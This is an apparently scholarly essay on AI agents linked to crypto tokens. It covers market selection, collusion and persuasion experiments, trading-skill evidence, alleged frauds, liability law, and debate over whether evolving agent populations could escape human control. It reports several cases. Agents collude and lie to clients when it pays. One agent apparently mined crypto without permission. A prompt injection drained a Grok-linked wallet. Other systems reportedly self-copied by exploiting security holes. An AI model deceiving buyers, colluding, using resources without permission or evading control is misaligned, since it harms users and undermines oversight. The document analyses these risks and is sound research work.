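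Han and colleagues also studied imitation. Eight agents each decided whether to collude, and could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. If enough of them colluded, their capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, the colluders lost 20%. The researchers had trained some of the models not to collude. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes led more agents to join, and the effect of the training wore off. When six or eight colluders were needed, early failures reduced collusion, often to almost nothing.

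The agents did whatever had recently worked, so the payoffs determined whether they behaved well or badly. Trained behavior could also persist under pressure. In a bargaining game where agents scored one another's proposals, a model trained to stick to its assigned side kept doing so over six rounds, while the untrained version gave way more and more.

### Persuasion, honesty and competence

In these experiments, pushing a model to persuade usually lowered its accuracy, but Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained fewer unsupported numbers. The clearest reward for lying is in Ying and colleagues' bidding game, where the client's decision depends on promises that only the bidder can check. But in political conversations, an additional false statement persuaded people no more than an additional true one. If that also holds for token promotion, selection would favor agents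 that say a lot but do little to favor lying itself. Unless somebody checks what those agents say, more of it would be false.

The link with competence is harder to judge. Comparisons between models broadly fit the earlier guess that the link is positive across different models, but they don't show whether it is positive among agents that run on the same model. None of the persuasion studies tested a model's mathematics or programming before and after training it to please people, so nobody knows whether it became worse at either. Factual accuracy is a poor substitute for such a test, because a model that makes a false claim may still be capable of giving the correct answer.

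This gap matters because, in the earlier example with two traits, even a slight negative covariance canceled buyers' preference for competent agents. Researchers could measure the covariance fairly easily by giving the same tasks, with checkable answers, to El and Zou's trained and untrained models, which differ only in the extra training.

### Approving and buying

The simulated shoppers and voters chose what they preferred, whereas a speculator in Keynes's contest can disagree with a post and still trade on it. Suppose she thinks an agent's boast is false but sees a 30% chance that enough people will believe it to double the token's price. Otherwise, she expects to lose a quarter of her money before she can sell. Her expected return is 0.3 × 100% − 0.7 × 25%, or 12.5%, so she buys. An audience that sees through a lie can withdraw its approval, but a market of speculators may reward a lie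 that none of them believes, as long as each expects other people to believe it.

Money can also make people more careful. A trader who wrongly believes that a creator has sold no tokens can lose her stake, whereas a survey participant loses nothing by believing a false claim. The trader can also check the claim on the blockchain. Buyers might therefore punish lies about wallets and trades more than the survey participants punished lies about politics, yet have no reason to check a story about the agent's personality.

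Approval experiments also give each voter one vote and usually make them choose between two messages. In a token market, buyers' influence depends on how much money they spend, and they can ignore both agents. An agent's main difficulty there is getting noticed, but El and Zou's models never had to compete for attention because the characters read everything. Of their three measures, social media likes are probably closest to what a token-linked agent needs, since likes help a post spread before anyone has bought anything.

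A direct comparison would use the same agents and two groups of people. One group would say which agent it preferred. The other would receive a small amount of money to buy the agents' tokens, which it could later sell to newcomers. Researchers could then train one copy of a model on the first group's choices and another on the second group's purchases, and test both for accuracy and skill. If the copy trained on purchases made more false claims or did worse work, the difference would be due to speculation rather than competition for approval.

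## When does competence raise a token's price?

A speculator pays for an agent's skill only if she expects later buyers to pay for it too. The best argument that they will is that skill, unlike a joke or a rumor, can keep producing something after the excitement ends. A competent agent might earn money for its token holders, outlast rivals that run out of funds, or build up results that new buyers can check. If so, competence would matter little during a launch, since half of Pump.fun's successful tokens graduate within minutes, but more over months and years.

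### How skill could reach the price

Earnings are the most direct link. Suppose an agent earns E dollars a year and passes a share s to its token holders, who want a yearly return of r for their risk. If the earnings are steady, the token's total value is:

V = sE/r + H

A token's price is the value of the earnings its agent passes on to holders, plus whatever buyers add because they hope to resell at a higher price. Suppose an agent earns $200,000 a year and passes on half of it. To holders who want a 40% annual return, that income is worth $250,000. Doubling the agent's earnings would double the token's value if buyers add nothing for resale, but would raise it by only 2.4% if they add $10 million. If holders receive none of the earnings, as with a memecoin, extra earnings can affect the price only by giving speculators a better story to bet on.

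Skill at surviving could also raise a token's price. An agent that manages its funds well can pay for computing through a bad month, and one that launches its token safely loses less of the cheap early supply to snipers. This affects the price only if running out of money is a real danger and buyers care whether the agent will exist next year. The skill also has to be the agent's own. It wasn't at Spore.fun, where developers wrote the launch defenses.

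A prompt can make a language model more careful with money. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had agents trade through replays of three periods in the US stock market. One added rule, to hold 30% cash when the market looked uncertain or risky, cut the share of its portfolio that one model held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and the portfolio's largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points. Imitators can easily copy a rule like this because it is just a line of text.

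A track record affects the price if buyers can check it, believe that it reflects skill, and expect others to believe so too. A public wallet lets buyers check a trading agent's record, but it can also reduce the agent's profits. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) cites research showing that other traders can watch such a wallet, anticipate the agent's trades and buy first.

### What stands behind agent tokens

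Yu, Zhao and Sui compared the value of ten agents' tokens with the money in the agents' treasuries. Established exchange and lending services on blockchains have tokens worth less than the funds they hold. For agents, the ratio was usually much higher:

| Agent | Highest token value | Largest treasury | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z (Eliza) | $2.7 billion | $23 million | 118 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275 million | $172,000 | 1,600 |
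| Vader AI | $143 million | $27,500 | 5,200 |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,200 | 10,100 |
| TOPKEK | $2.3 million | $1.4 million | 1.6 |
| kotopia | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | 1.0 |

The paper's text says that Vader AI's ratio also exceeds 10,000, but its figures give about 5,200. Across all ten agents, the rank correlation between token value and treasury size is only 0.16, and slightly negative without ai16z.

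The size of a treasury is a poor measure of skill because the money may have come from selling tokens. The timing of its growth is better evidence. If good management had been driving the price, we would expect the treasury to grow first, but nearly all the treasuries peaked after the token did, often by days or weeks.

Profits didn't reliably reach token holders either. In a partly different group of 11 agent projects, the treasuries were $34.3 million ahead at the latest count, while 925,323 holders had together lost $191.7 million. Truth Terminal's holders were $24.1 million ahead even though its treasury had lost money. Aiccelerate's treasury had made money, but its roughly 10,000 holders had lost about $166 million, equal to 87% of the net loss. Some of that loss may not be real, because the method counts tokens received for free as purchases at that day's price. The median holder's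 result, which is less sensitive to this problem, was zero or slightly negative for every project.

Developers at the two main agent platforms told Yu, Zhao and Sui that human skill matters. The ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that successful agents had founders with trading expertise who were willing to identify themselves. If they are right, copying a successful agent's prompt does not copy the competence that made it successful.

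The best evidence linking price to technical work comes from *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose latest version uses data from September 2026. The paper identifies 364 projects with both a token and public code. Of the 170 whose tokens were worth more than $1 million, 71% had updated their code in the past 180 days, compared with 55% of the other 194. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a valuable token can help pay for programming as well as result from it. The projects also include whole blockchains and computing networks, which tend to have both active code and valuable tokens, and some of the updates may be trivial.

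Survival alone did little to support prices. Of 275 tokens that were trading in April 2025, 71% were still trading 17 months later, but the survivors' combined value had fallen 35.5%. In a smaller group that Shen and colleagues followed closely, the median surviving project kept 22% of its value, and the median for agents that trade or manage money was 9%. Only two projects, Venice.ai and Theoriq, more than doubled, and each rose more than twelvefold. Real use might have supported their prices, but the study has no revenue figures to show whether it did.

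Agents earned very little from one another where researchers could observe it. Shen and colleagues examined x402, a system that lets programs pay for online services. One widely used contract had handled 432,913 payments totaling $130,171, with a median of about a tenth of a cent. Other contracts and blockchains may have handled more.

Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, argued that most leading AI tokens are speculative instruments. Most of the computing happens off the blockchain, so the service could often run without the token. This is an argument about design rather than a test of prices. A token that a service doesn't technically need could still be valuable if the service shares its revenue with holders.

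Where value accumulates, it may go more to the marketplace than to the agents. In their 2026 survey, Xia and colleagues put the Virtuals token at about $409 million, around 90% of the combined value of 13 listed projects. The other twelve average roughly $4 million each. People need the Virtuals token to buy an agent's token on the platform, so trading in agents creates demand for it whether or not the agents are competent.

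### aixbt's picks

aixbt is an agent that comments on crypto markets on X and names tokens that it considers promising. People follow it for its supposed skill, so it is a better test than Truth Terminal. In January 2025 BeInCrypto reported that aixbt had promoted 416 tokens, of which 48% had risen, with an average return of 19%. More than half of its picks had therefore failed to rise, and the average depended on large gains among the others. An average of 19% is also hard to judge without knowing how much similar tokens rose over the same days.

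Influence is a bigger problem. Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical characteristics, and potential value accumulation path*, found that a mention by aixbt sets off a surge, especially in AI tokens worth less than $100 million. Aixbt's returns therefore reflect both its foresight and the effect of its own posts. That effect doesn't last among human influencers, for whom the Kelley School of Business reports that the average first-day gain had become a loss of 6.53% by day 30. An agent with many followers could look skilled over a day or two even if it chose tokens at random.

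A simple experiment could separate foresight from influence. The agent would record every pick on the blockchain in encrypted form, and a coin toss would decide whether it also posted the pick. Gains on the unposted picks, beyond those of similar tokens, would measure foresight, and any additional gain on the posted picks would measure influence.

aixbt's measured performance says little about why its own token had value. The combined value of agent tokens peaked in January 2025, the same month as these two reports, and Yu, Zhao and Sui put the later fall at 88 to 99% by mid-2025. In a collapse that broad, it is hard to see any effect of one agent's accuracy. Buyers weren't paying for aixbt's treasury either. On 30 November 2025 its wallet held $3,393, and the token had 421,080 holders, which works out at less than a cent each.

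aixbt's data service is a more plausible source of value. Solana Compass describes a system in which software developers can get topic lists for free but need an account key for everything else. If customers pay for accurate data and some of the money reaches token holders, better work could raise the price. A fair test would follow the accuracy of the picks, the service's revenue and the token's price over the same months.

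### Can a contest tell skill from luck?

Trading contests could give a quicker answer. In the first season of Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade crypto perpetuals, contracts that let a trader bet on a coin's price with borrowed money. No human intervened. But according to *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), Nof1 cautioned that the season was short and that its results were statistically weak and sensitive to the wording of the prompts.

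A rough formula shows how weak a short contest is. Let α be the yearly return by which a trader can expect to beat the market, and σ the yearly volatility of that excess return. The number of years before the edge stands out from the noise, at twice its standard error, is about:

T = (2σ/α)²

If σ is 40%, a trader with an edge of 20% a year needs 16 years to establish it. Even an edge as large as 80% takes a year.

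Wang measured the luck by running the same model twice on the same days, changing only the random seed. The two runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 test differed by 8.7 points. None of the 91 runs showed a statistically significant return beyond what the agent's exposure to the market and to styles of stock would predict. Those exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The six models ranged from a small open one to mid-sized commercial ones, so stronger models might do better.

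Rankings can also reverse when the setting changes. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 32 automated methods on 2025 prices, then ran the better ones on new prices with simulated money. The second test included eight machine-learning methods that had all made money on the 2025 data, but only two of them made money again. It also included six other methods, most of which used language models, and these all made money after losing it on the 2025 data.

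The researchers then gave real money to four methods for four weeks. Bitcoin rose 11.6%, and none of the methods beat it. The best, which used the language model Qwen, made 3.7%. It made 10.1% with simulated money over the same four weeks, so even a current record can mislead if the trades were simulated.

Larger trials with real money also found no skill at predicting prices. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports none among the 3,505 memecoin traders of DX Terminal Pro, or in a second fleet of more than 500 agents that traded perpetuals from June to August 2026 and lost money.

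A contest that makes its winner famous may even favor recklessness. An agent with no edge is more likely to finish first if it makes large, risky bets, and a bad result leaves it no less famous than a mediocre one. Developers who copied the winner would then copy its risk-taking.

### Paying for results

Several changes to the rules could make competence pay better. One is to pay an agent only for verified work. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes how a blockchain contract could hold a customer's payment until the agent submits proof that it has finished the job. Virtuals already has an escrow system for jobs between agents. The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, which fined wrong answers, gives some reason to expect that such payments would select for accuracy.

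Escrow works only if a program or a trusted judge can check the work. Software can check a calculation but can't easily judge whether a market commentary was worth reading. Operators can also hire their own agents to create a false sales history. Shen and colleagues found that about 80% of the money in their x402 record moved on one day, when a payment of $9,997 passed through a chain of wallets in smaller and smaller pieces. At least 42% of that day's total was the same money counted again.

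### Giving holders a claim

Paying an agent for good work raises its token's price only if holders benefit from that income. Yu, Zhao and Sui suggest letting holders exchange tokens for a share of the treasury, or having the agent use its income to buy back its tokens. Xia and colleagues list an Ethereum standard for sharing revenue, but it is still a draft and doesn't provide trial results.

The right to redeem a token for its share of the treasury sets a floor under its price. If a treasury holds $1 million and there are 10 million tokens, nobody has reason to sell one for less than ten cents. But redemption doesn't limit how high the price can go, so a token could trade at a hundred times its share of the treasury. Exchange-traded funds stay close to the value of their assets because large traders can create new shares at that value as well as redeem old ones. Agent tokens would need a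 similar way to create new tokens to keep their price close to the treasury's value.

An operator could also fake the revenue. Suppose the operator owns 60% of a token and pays the agent $100,000 while posing as a customer. If the agent passes all of it to holders, $60,000 comes back, so the scheme costs the operator $40,000. If buyers value the token at ten times its yearly revenue, the operator's holding gains $600,000, at least until buyers discover that the operator was the customer.

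### Waiting longer

Longer evaluation periods give luck more time to even out. They work best where an agent can make many separate, checkable judgments, because each one adds evidence. *Foresight Arena* (2026) scores agents' forecasts on a blockchain against the odds in a prediction market. It estimates that detecting a small edge takes at least 50 rounds, based on theory and simulation because the contest had not yet produced enough live results.

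The obvious way to cheat is to enter many agents. Out of 100 agents with no skill, two or three will score more than two standard errors above average by luck, and the operator can shut down the rest. A public list of every agent an operator has started would expose this, but new identities are easy to create. On one blockchain, Shen and colleagues found 54 addresses that had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Reviews are no safer. On another blockchain, a single address had written every review.

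Making insiders wait before they sell would help in a different way. Marino and colleagues showed that Pump.fun's creators have a reason to sell just before graduation. If creators had to keep their tokens for a year, they would care more about what buyers thought after a year of watching the agent than about a good first hour. However, a creator could get around the rule by buying through hidden wallets, and a year of skillful promotion would be as profitable as a year of good work.

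### Putting money at risk

A deposit makes failure expensive. Suppose an agent charges P for a job it can't do, and a check catches bad work with probability q. If the agent then loses both its payment and a deposit of D, cheating stops being profitable when:

D > P(1 − q)/q

For a $1,000 job and a 25% chance of detection, the deposit has to exceed $3,000. A skilled agent that fails one job in twenty would lose about $38 of its deposit per job on average, so the rule costs it little.

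The best-known working example of staking on performance is Numerai, a hedge fund that buys predictions from outsiders. Forecasters stake its token on their predictions and lose part of the stake if the predictions do badly. Mafrur describes Bittensor, a network that pays participants according to the quality of their AI models' output. Xu proposes staking reputation instead, which would help agents that have no money, but an operator who can buy good reviews would have little to lose.

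Deposits favor wealthy operators, who can stake more and survive a run of bad luck. They also give operators a reason to bribe whoever judges the work. But Numerai avoids one weakness of agent tokens. All its forecasters earn the same token, so a forecaster who does well gets more of it without having to persuade anyone to buy a token of its own.

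## What misuse does this selection encourage?

Most agent tokens don't require a deposit like Numerai's, so an agent that misleads buyers usually keeps the money. The deception may come from the agent's operator or from an outsider who has taken over the agent. The agent may also have learned that misleading posts make money, without anyone intending it to deceive buyers.

### Operators who deceive buyers

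An operator who uses an agent to mislead buyers intends the harm and profits from trading fees and token sales. The operator could stop at any time but has little reason to, so platforms usually have to block the account and courts have to recover the money.

The most detailed allegations concern Zerebro, which its founders, Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes, advertised in late 2024 as a "jailbroken" agent that acted on its own. In *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), a proposed class action in New York, the investor Jonathan Beckwith alleges that the agent could not function without human scripting and oversight, and that the founders secretly ran the market for the token through dozens of wallets and sold to the public at inflated prices. The complaint traces more than $12 million from these wallets to exchanges and estimates the founders' total takings at about $50 million. ABA Journal's *Crypto founder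 who allegedly staged his death* reports an allegation that Yu faked a suicide as the price collapsed. No court has established any of these figures, and the founders' takings are not the same as buyers' losses.

According to the complaint, the founders got their tokens at "effectively zero cost". They bought about 153 million, or 15% of the supply, in the same transaction that created the coin. A purchase of that size costs about $1,000 on Pump.fun's curve, so anyone with that much money could have done the same without an agent.

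Investors made a similar complaint about ai16z, the project behind the ElizaOS framework, which promised a fund run by an AI agent named Marc AIndreessen. Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarizes an April 2026 suit in which Gorka Pikabea alleged that humans operated the agent. Pikabea also alleged that the project replaced its tokens in late 2025 with ten times as many new ones and gave existing holders only 60% of them. The suit identified 3,945 wallets that had lost money.

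The project's founder, Shaw Walters, called the claim "ridiculous" but settled by handing over the remaining treasury, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). Walters said the project couldn't afford to fight the case, so the settlement doesn't show whether the allegations were true.

In both cases, the alleged lie was that an AI was acting by itself. GOAT's price had already shown that buyers will pay for that story, which gives people a reason to pass off their own actions as an AI's. If the allegations are true, the two tokens' success is poor evidence about which traits the market rewards in real agents.

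Other schemes advertise AI but involve no agent. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, describes an SEC lawsuit over a supposed AI crypto trading platform run through WhatsApp groups. The SEC alleges that two shell entities impersonated real financial advisers, advertised AI trading signals that never existed, and took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors.

Automated promotion certainly exists on Moltbook, but it is unclear how much buyers have lost to it. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 2,411 identical token-minting messages under 136 agent names, and infers that a few operators ran many of the promoting agents. Posts that mentioned crypto scored 64% lower than other posts but drew 35% more comments, which might satisfy an operator who wants attention rather than approval.

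### Agents that drift into deception

An agent could also begin to deceive buyers without being told to. Suppose it writes twenty announcements, one of which falsely claims that a large exchange is about to list its token. That post attracts the most buyers, so the agent records the success in its memory and makes more such claims. Nobody intended the harm, but the operator and the early holders profit from it. The operator can stop the false claims by reading the posts and correcting the agent, and an operator who notices the lie but leaves the agent running has chosen to deceive buyers.

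No known token fraud clearly fits this description. The nearest reported case, in Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), is an agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission while an Alibaba-affiliated team was training it. It misused computing power but did not mislead any buyers. Drift toward deception is still plausible, since bidding agents in laboratory tests lied to clients even when their instructions didn't mention deception.

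Drift would also be hard to recognize. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 175,036 Moltbook agents but cannot determine which acted alone and which had people directing or operating them. *When Agents Talk* points out that an operator can write manipulation into an agent's configuration files, which the agent will carry out in its routine posts. The files and logs could show what happened, but usually only the operator has them. An operator whose agent has lied also has a reason to blame drift.

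### Outsiders who take over an agent

In a takeover, the outsider intends the harm and keeps the profit, while the operator or the agent's followers lose money. In May 2026 an outsider induced Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a crypto trading agent, to send away 3 billion DRB tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of the money came back, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account alone controlled it. xAI may therefore have had no separate way to block the transfer.

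That outsider took tokens from a wallet but did not sell anything to Grok's followers. Hackers who took over Ayrey's personal account in 2024 used it to advertise their own coin, and a popular agent's account could be used the same way. An account with more followers is worth more to a thief, so agents that do well in an attention market also become better targets. Outsiders can also influence an agent without its password, as Spore.fun's users did by poisoning an agent's memory.

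Operators can reduce the risk by securing their accounts and limiting how much an agent can spend without approval. Platforms can freeze stolen accounts, but they can also cause the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that Moltbook exposed login credentials, private messages and almost 35,000 owners' email addresses, all of which would help an impersonator.

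### The law in late 2026

On 27 February 2025, SEC staff issued a statement that typical memecoins are not securities under US law, though this was only the staff's view and did not have the force of law. Part of their reasoning was that people usually buy memecoins for entertainment, social interaction and culture (National Law Review, *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Meme Coins*, 2025). *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* (Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues, 2025) notes that the staff's view also puts most memecoins outside the SEC's fraud enforcement, and that it remained unclear who would oversee them.

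The Securities and Exchange Commission issued an interpretation on 17 March 2026, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission joined, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets Superseding 2019 Staff Framework*. It classes memecoins as "digital collectibles", which are not securities. But as Quinn Emanuel's *SEC Issues Landmark Interpretation Classifying Crypto Assets* explains, courts must still apply the Supreme Court's 1946 Howey test, under which a sale is an investment contract, and so falls under securities law, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's efforts. The sale of a token can meet this test even if the token itself is not a security.

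This exception could matter for agents. Zerebro's founders allegedly told buyers that the token would gain value as their platform grew, which sounds much more like an investment contract than selling a dog-themed coin with no promises attached. Even so, neither Beckwith nor Pikabea brought a securities claim. Such claims can fail. Perera (2026), in *Caitlyn Jenner's Crypto Token Isn't A Security, Judge Says*, reports that a California federal judge permanently dismissed a suit over the token Jenner had created and promoted.

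Beckwith and Pikabea relied instead on laws that apply whether or not a token is a security, including New York's laws on deceptive practices and false advertising. Beckwith also alleges fraud, which requires proof that the defendants knew their statements were false. New York's deceptive practices law requires proof that the conduct was materially misleading and harmed consumers, but not that anyone meant to deceive them. It is therefore a better fit than fraud law for an agent that has drifted, provided the buyer can find somebody to sue. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices without proving intent, but federal prosecutors must prove intent in wire fraud cases.

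Suing the marketplace over a scam token is difficult. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses 'Scam Token' State Law Claims* reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed investors' claims against the creator of a decentralized exchange where they had lost money on scam tokens from unidentified issuers. Courts might treat a launch platform differently if it had helped promote a token.

Congress has not filled these gaps. In September 2026 the Senate voted 49–50 on taking up the Clarity Act, a broad crypto bill, and so fell short of the 60 votes needed. According to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026), senators never voted separately on the bill's rules against market manipulation. California did tighten its crypto-fraud rules that month, Newsroom America reports.

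The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied in full since 30 December 2024, includes rules against market abuse. They forbid trading on inside information and spreading claims about a crypto-asset that a person knows, or should know, are false or misleading. They also forbid people to buy an asset, publish an opinion about it and profit from the effect without disclosing their interest. An operator whose agent praises a token that the operator secretly holds could easily break this last rule. The rules apply even to conduct outside the EU, but only for assets that trade on a platform covered by the regulation, or that someone has applied to have traded on one. A coin that trades only on Pump.fun probably falls outside them.

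### Who answers for an agent and its offspring?

Buyers can't sue a program, because the law doesn't treat AI software as a legal person. Qu and colleagues explain that courts usually hold developers, deployers or operators responsible. They cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. That case may not help token buyers much, because product liability usually covers injuries and damaged property rather than purely financial losses.

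Losing control of an agent should not automatically excuse the person who launched it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses the concern that operators could escape liability by failing to control their agents if liability depended only on blame. Xia and colleagues cite an argument for avoiding this problem with the existing doctrines of strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for another, as an employer does for an employee. It is unsettled how either would work when one agent delegates a task to another.

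Sealed hardware makes an agent harder to supervise. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) argues that responsibility for such an agent is spread across the companies that supply its model and hardware, the computing network and the token holders, none of whom can see inside it or stop it. But somebody launched the agent, and blockchain records may show who received its money. X or an exchange can also cut it off from buyers without opening the hardware.

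Hu and Rong ask whether the original developers, the agent itself or the people who chose to deal with it should answer for losses caused by the agent's descendants. At Spore.fun the developers are the most natural choice, because they wrote the launch code and kept a kill switch. Token holders who voted on a child's traits had some influence but no comparable power to stop it. If a stranger starts a modified copy of open-source code, the stranger is that copy's operator, and the original programmer's responsibility is much weaker. The hardest case is a program that copies itself many times after its first operator has disappeared. Holding that operator liable for every descendant would encourage people to limit reproduction before launch, but it wouldn't help a buyer who can't find the operator.

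*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering every agent, including every copy, to an identified person or company. Participating systems would refuse to pass on certain actions by an unregistered copy. Such a register could work between companies that agree to use it, but an agent could still sell its token on an exchange that doesn't check registration.

Identifying the responsible person doesn't guarantee compensation either, since ai16z's known founder had only the project's remaining funds to offer. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a proposal to create special legal entities for AI agents and require them to carry insurance. Legal personhood without insurance or assets could make matters worse. Qu and colleagues warn that people might use it as a liability shield, and a buyer who sued an agent with no assets would recover nothing.

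### Does selection add anything to ordinary fraud?

People's deliberate choices explain the documented cases well. People named ai16z after a famous investment firm, and Zerebro's founders allegedly bought their tokens before the market could select anything. In *Lee v. Pasternak* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the founder of Believe, a crypto project, "ran the same play three times" under different token names and collected fees even on the sales that wiped buyers out. If that is true, the founder noticed what made money and repeated it, which doesn't require a population of agents.

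Selection could spread a deceptive habit whose advantage is too small for any one operator to notice. Suppose honest agents' tokens graduate 1% of the time and slightly deceptive agents' tokens 2% of the time. An operator would need about 2,300 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. But if developers across the market copy agents in proportion to their success, deceptive agents would still become more common. Starting from 10% of agents, they would reach 18% after one round of copying, 31% after two and 47% after three.

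These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes faithful copying and enough agents for luck to even out, while Spore.fun had only fourteen. The best-known tricks, such as faking demand or borrowing a famous name, have effects large enough for fraudsters to notice without statistics. Selection would therefore matter most for subtler habits, such as vague promises that buyers can't check.

Copying can also lead to deception that nobody intends. A developer might download a successful agent without realizing that its prompt encourages false claims, and may believe that it succeeds because it is funny. A prosecutor might then be unable to find anyone who knew the claims were false.

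The 2,411 identical posts on Moltbook are not evidence of this process, because selection requires differences between messages. A better test would breed agents whose operators had not asked for deception and compare them with a random control group, which Spore.fun lacked. If false claims spread further among these agents than in the control group, selection would be the likely cause.

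## Could selection by price make agent populations dangerous?

Most of the known harm from agent tokens has fallen on people who bought them. A larger worry is that whole populations of agents could come to harm people who never bought a token, through traits that nobody chose and that are hard to remove. The argument for expecting this has five premises:

1. Agents differ in ways that affect their tokens' prices.
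2. Copies inherit those differences.
3. Price decides which agents get copied.
4. The traits that spread in this way harm people.
5. They spread faster than people can correct them.

All five premises have to hold for the same agents at the same time. The premises about variation, inheritance and copying restate Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, with price as the cause of reproduction. Today's token markets meet these conditions only weakly.

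### Weak selection

In the arithmetic markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, rewriting only the prompts made one language model far more or far less accurate. This is some reason to doubt that agents running on the same model differ only superficially, even though its maker has trained it to refuse the same things whatever the prompt.

The model still affects the outcome of selection. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) in which agents could give up resources to help one another, and the more successful half of each generation survived to advise the next. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, agents on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and agents on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable trend. If token markets behave similarly, a market's effect could reverse when operators switch models.

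Inheritance is a bigger problem for the argument. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. They use several scales from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, including how faithfully a population copies its members and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Token-linked agents score low on the second scale because a price also reflects snipers, luck and the operator's money. Developers also take prompts and code from many unrelated agents, which mixes their lineages and makes it harder for selection to favor one of them. But a single useful trait may spread faster this way, as resistance genes do when bacteria swap them.

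Price directly triggers copying only when a program makes the copies, as in Spore.fun. Elsewhere, a person has to notice an agent and decide to imitate it. A dispute running since 2023 centers on whether such human choices make the process safe.

### Domesticated or feral?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, started the dispute with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that companies and governments under competitive pressure will hand decisions to whichever AI systems work best, and that the systems that spread will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Evolution usually favors selfish behavior, which helps an individual survive and multiply at others' expense. Altruism evolves mainly when it helps relatives or when others return the favor. Hendrycks doubted that either condition would protect people from far more capable AI systems.

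Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet people have bred many to be meek and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked humans. Boudry and Friederich think control over reproduction matters most. A population is domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and feral if it has escaped their control. They think Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Competition can also improve safety, as it did in aviation, where passengers cared about crashes and regulators set standards. But they agree that AI systems competing and copying themselves without supervision would be a grave danger.

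In April 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher drew a similar distinction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They find the comparison with domestic animals falsely reassuring, though. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay that also appeared as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), quotes their objections and answers them:

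| Müller, Steels and Szathmáry | Boudry's answer |
|---|---|
| Farmers bred animals for traits like the taste of milk. Developers select AI for intelligence, which is what lets people control animals. | Chess programs now far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. |
| So many people copy and modify open models that the process looks more like ecology than farming. | Thousands of uncoordinated breeders also produced dogs and medieval crops, and varied tastes pull in different directions. |
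| A platform may select for virality after a company has selected for docility. | This can do harm, as cigarettes do, but the harm comes from people seeking profit and not from blind evolution. |
| Imperfect control favors systems that evade it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. | This is true of feral systems, but the likely result is a long arms race, as with computer viruses. |

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) concede little. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited security holes to do so. They also argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. This problem is serious because an agent that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence.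 At that rate, a population that acts a million times a day might fail a thousand times a day.

Müller and colleagues want regulators to act before the evidence is complete, because the worst outcomes include the collapse of society. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that precaution can also cause harm, and cites the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. He adds that breeders have always judged animals by looks and behavior without understanding their genes. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree mainly about how close the danger is.

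In *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao object to the focus on selfishness. Harm can arise without it. In the arithmetic market that charged for length, agents became nearly useless although none of them pursued an interest of its own. Pilgrim and colleagues also mention research in which training models on insecure code made them misbehave much more broadly. A token market could likewise do harm through a correlated response.

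### When the breeders are speculators

Spore.fun's agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since the developers could end any of them, but they weren't necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred dogs to fight and that an army could breed AI to kill, so safety depends on what the breeders want.

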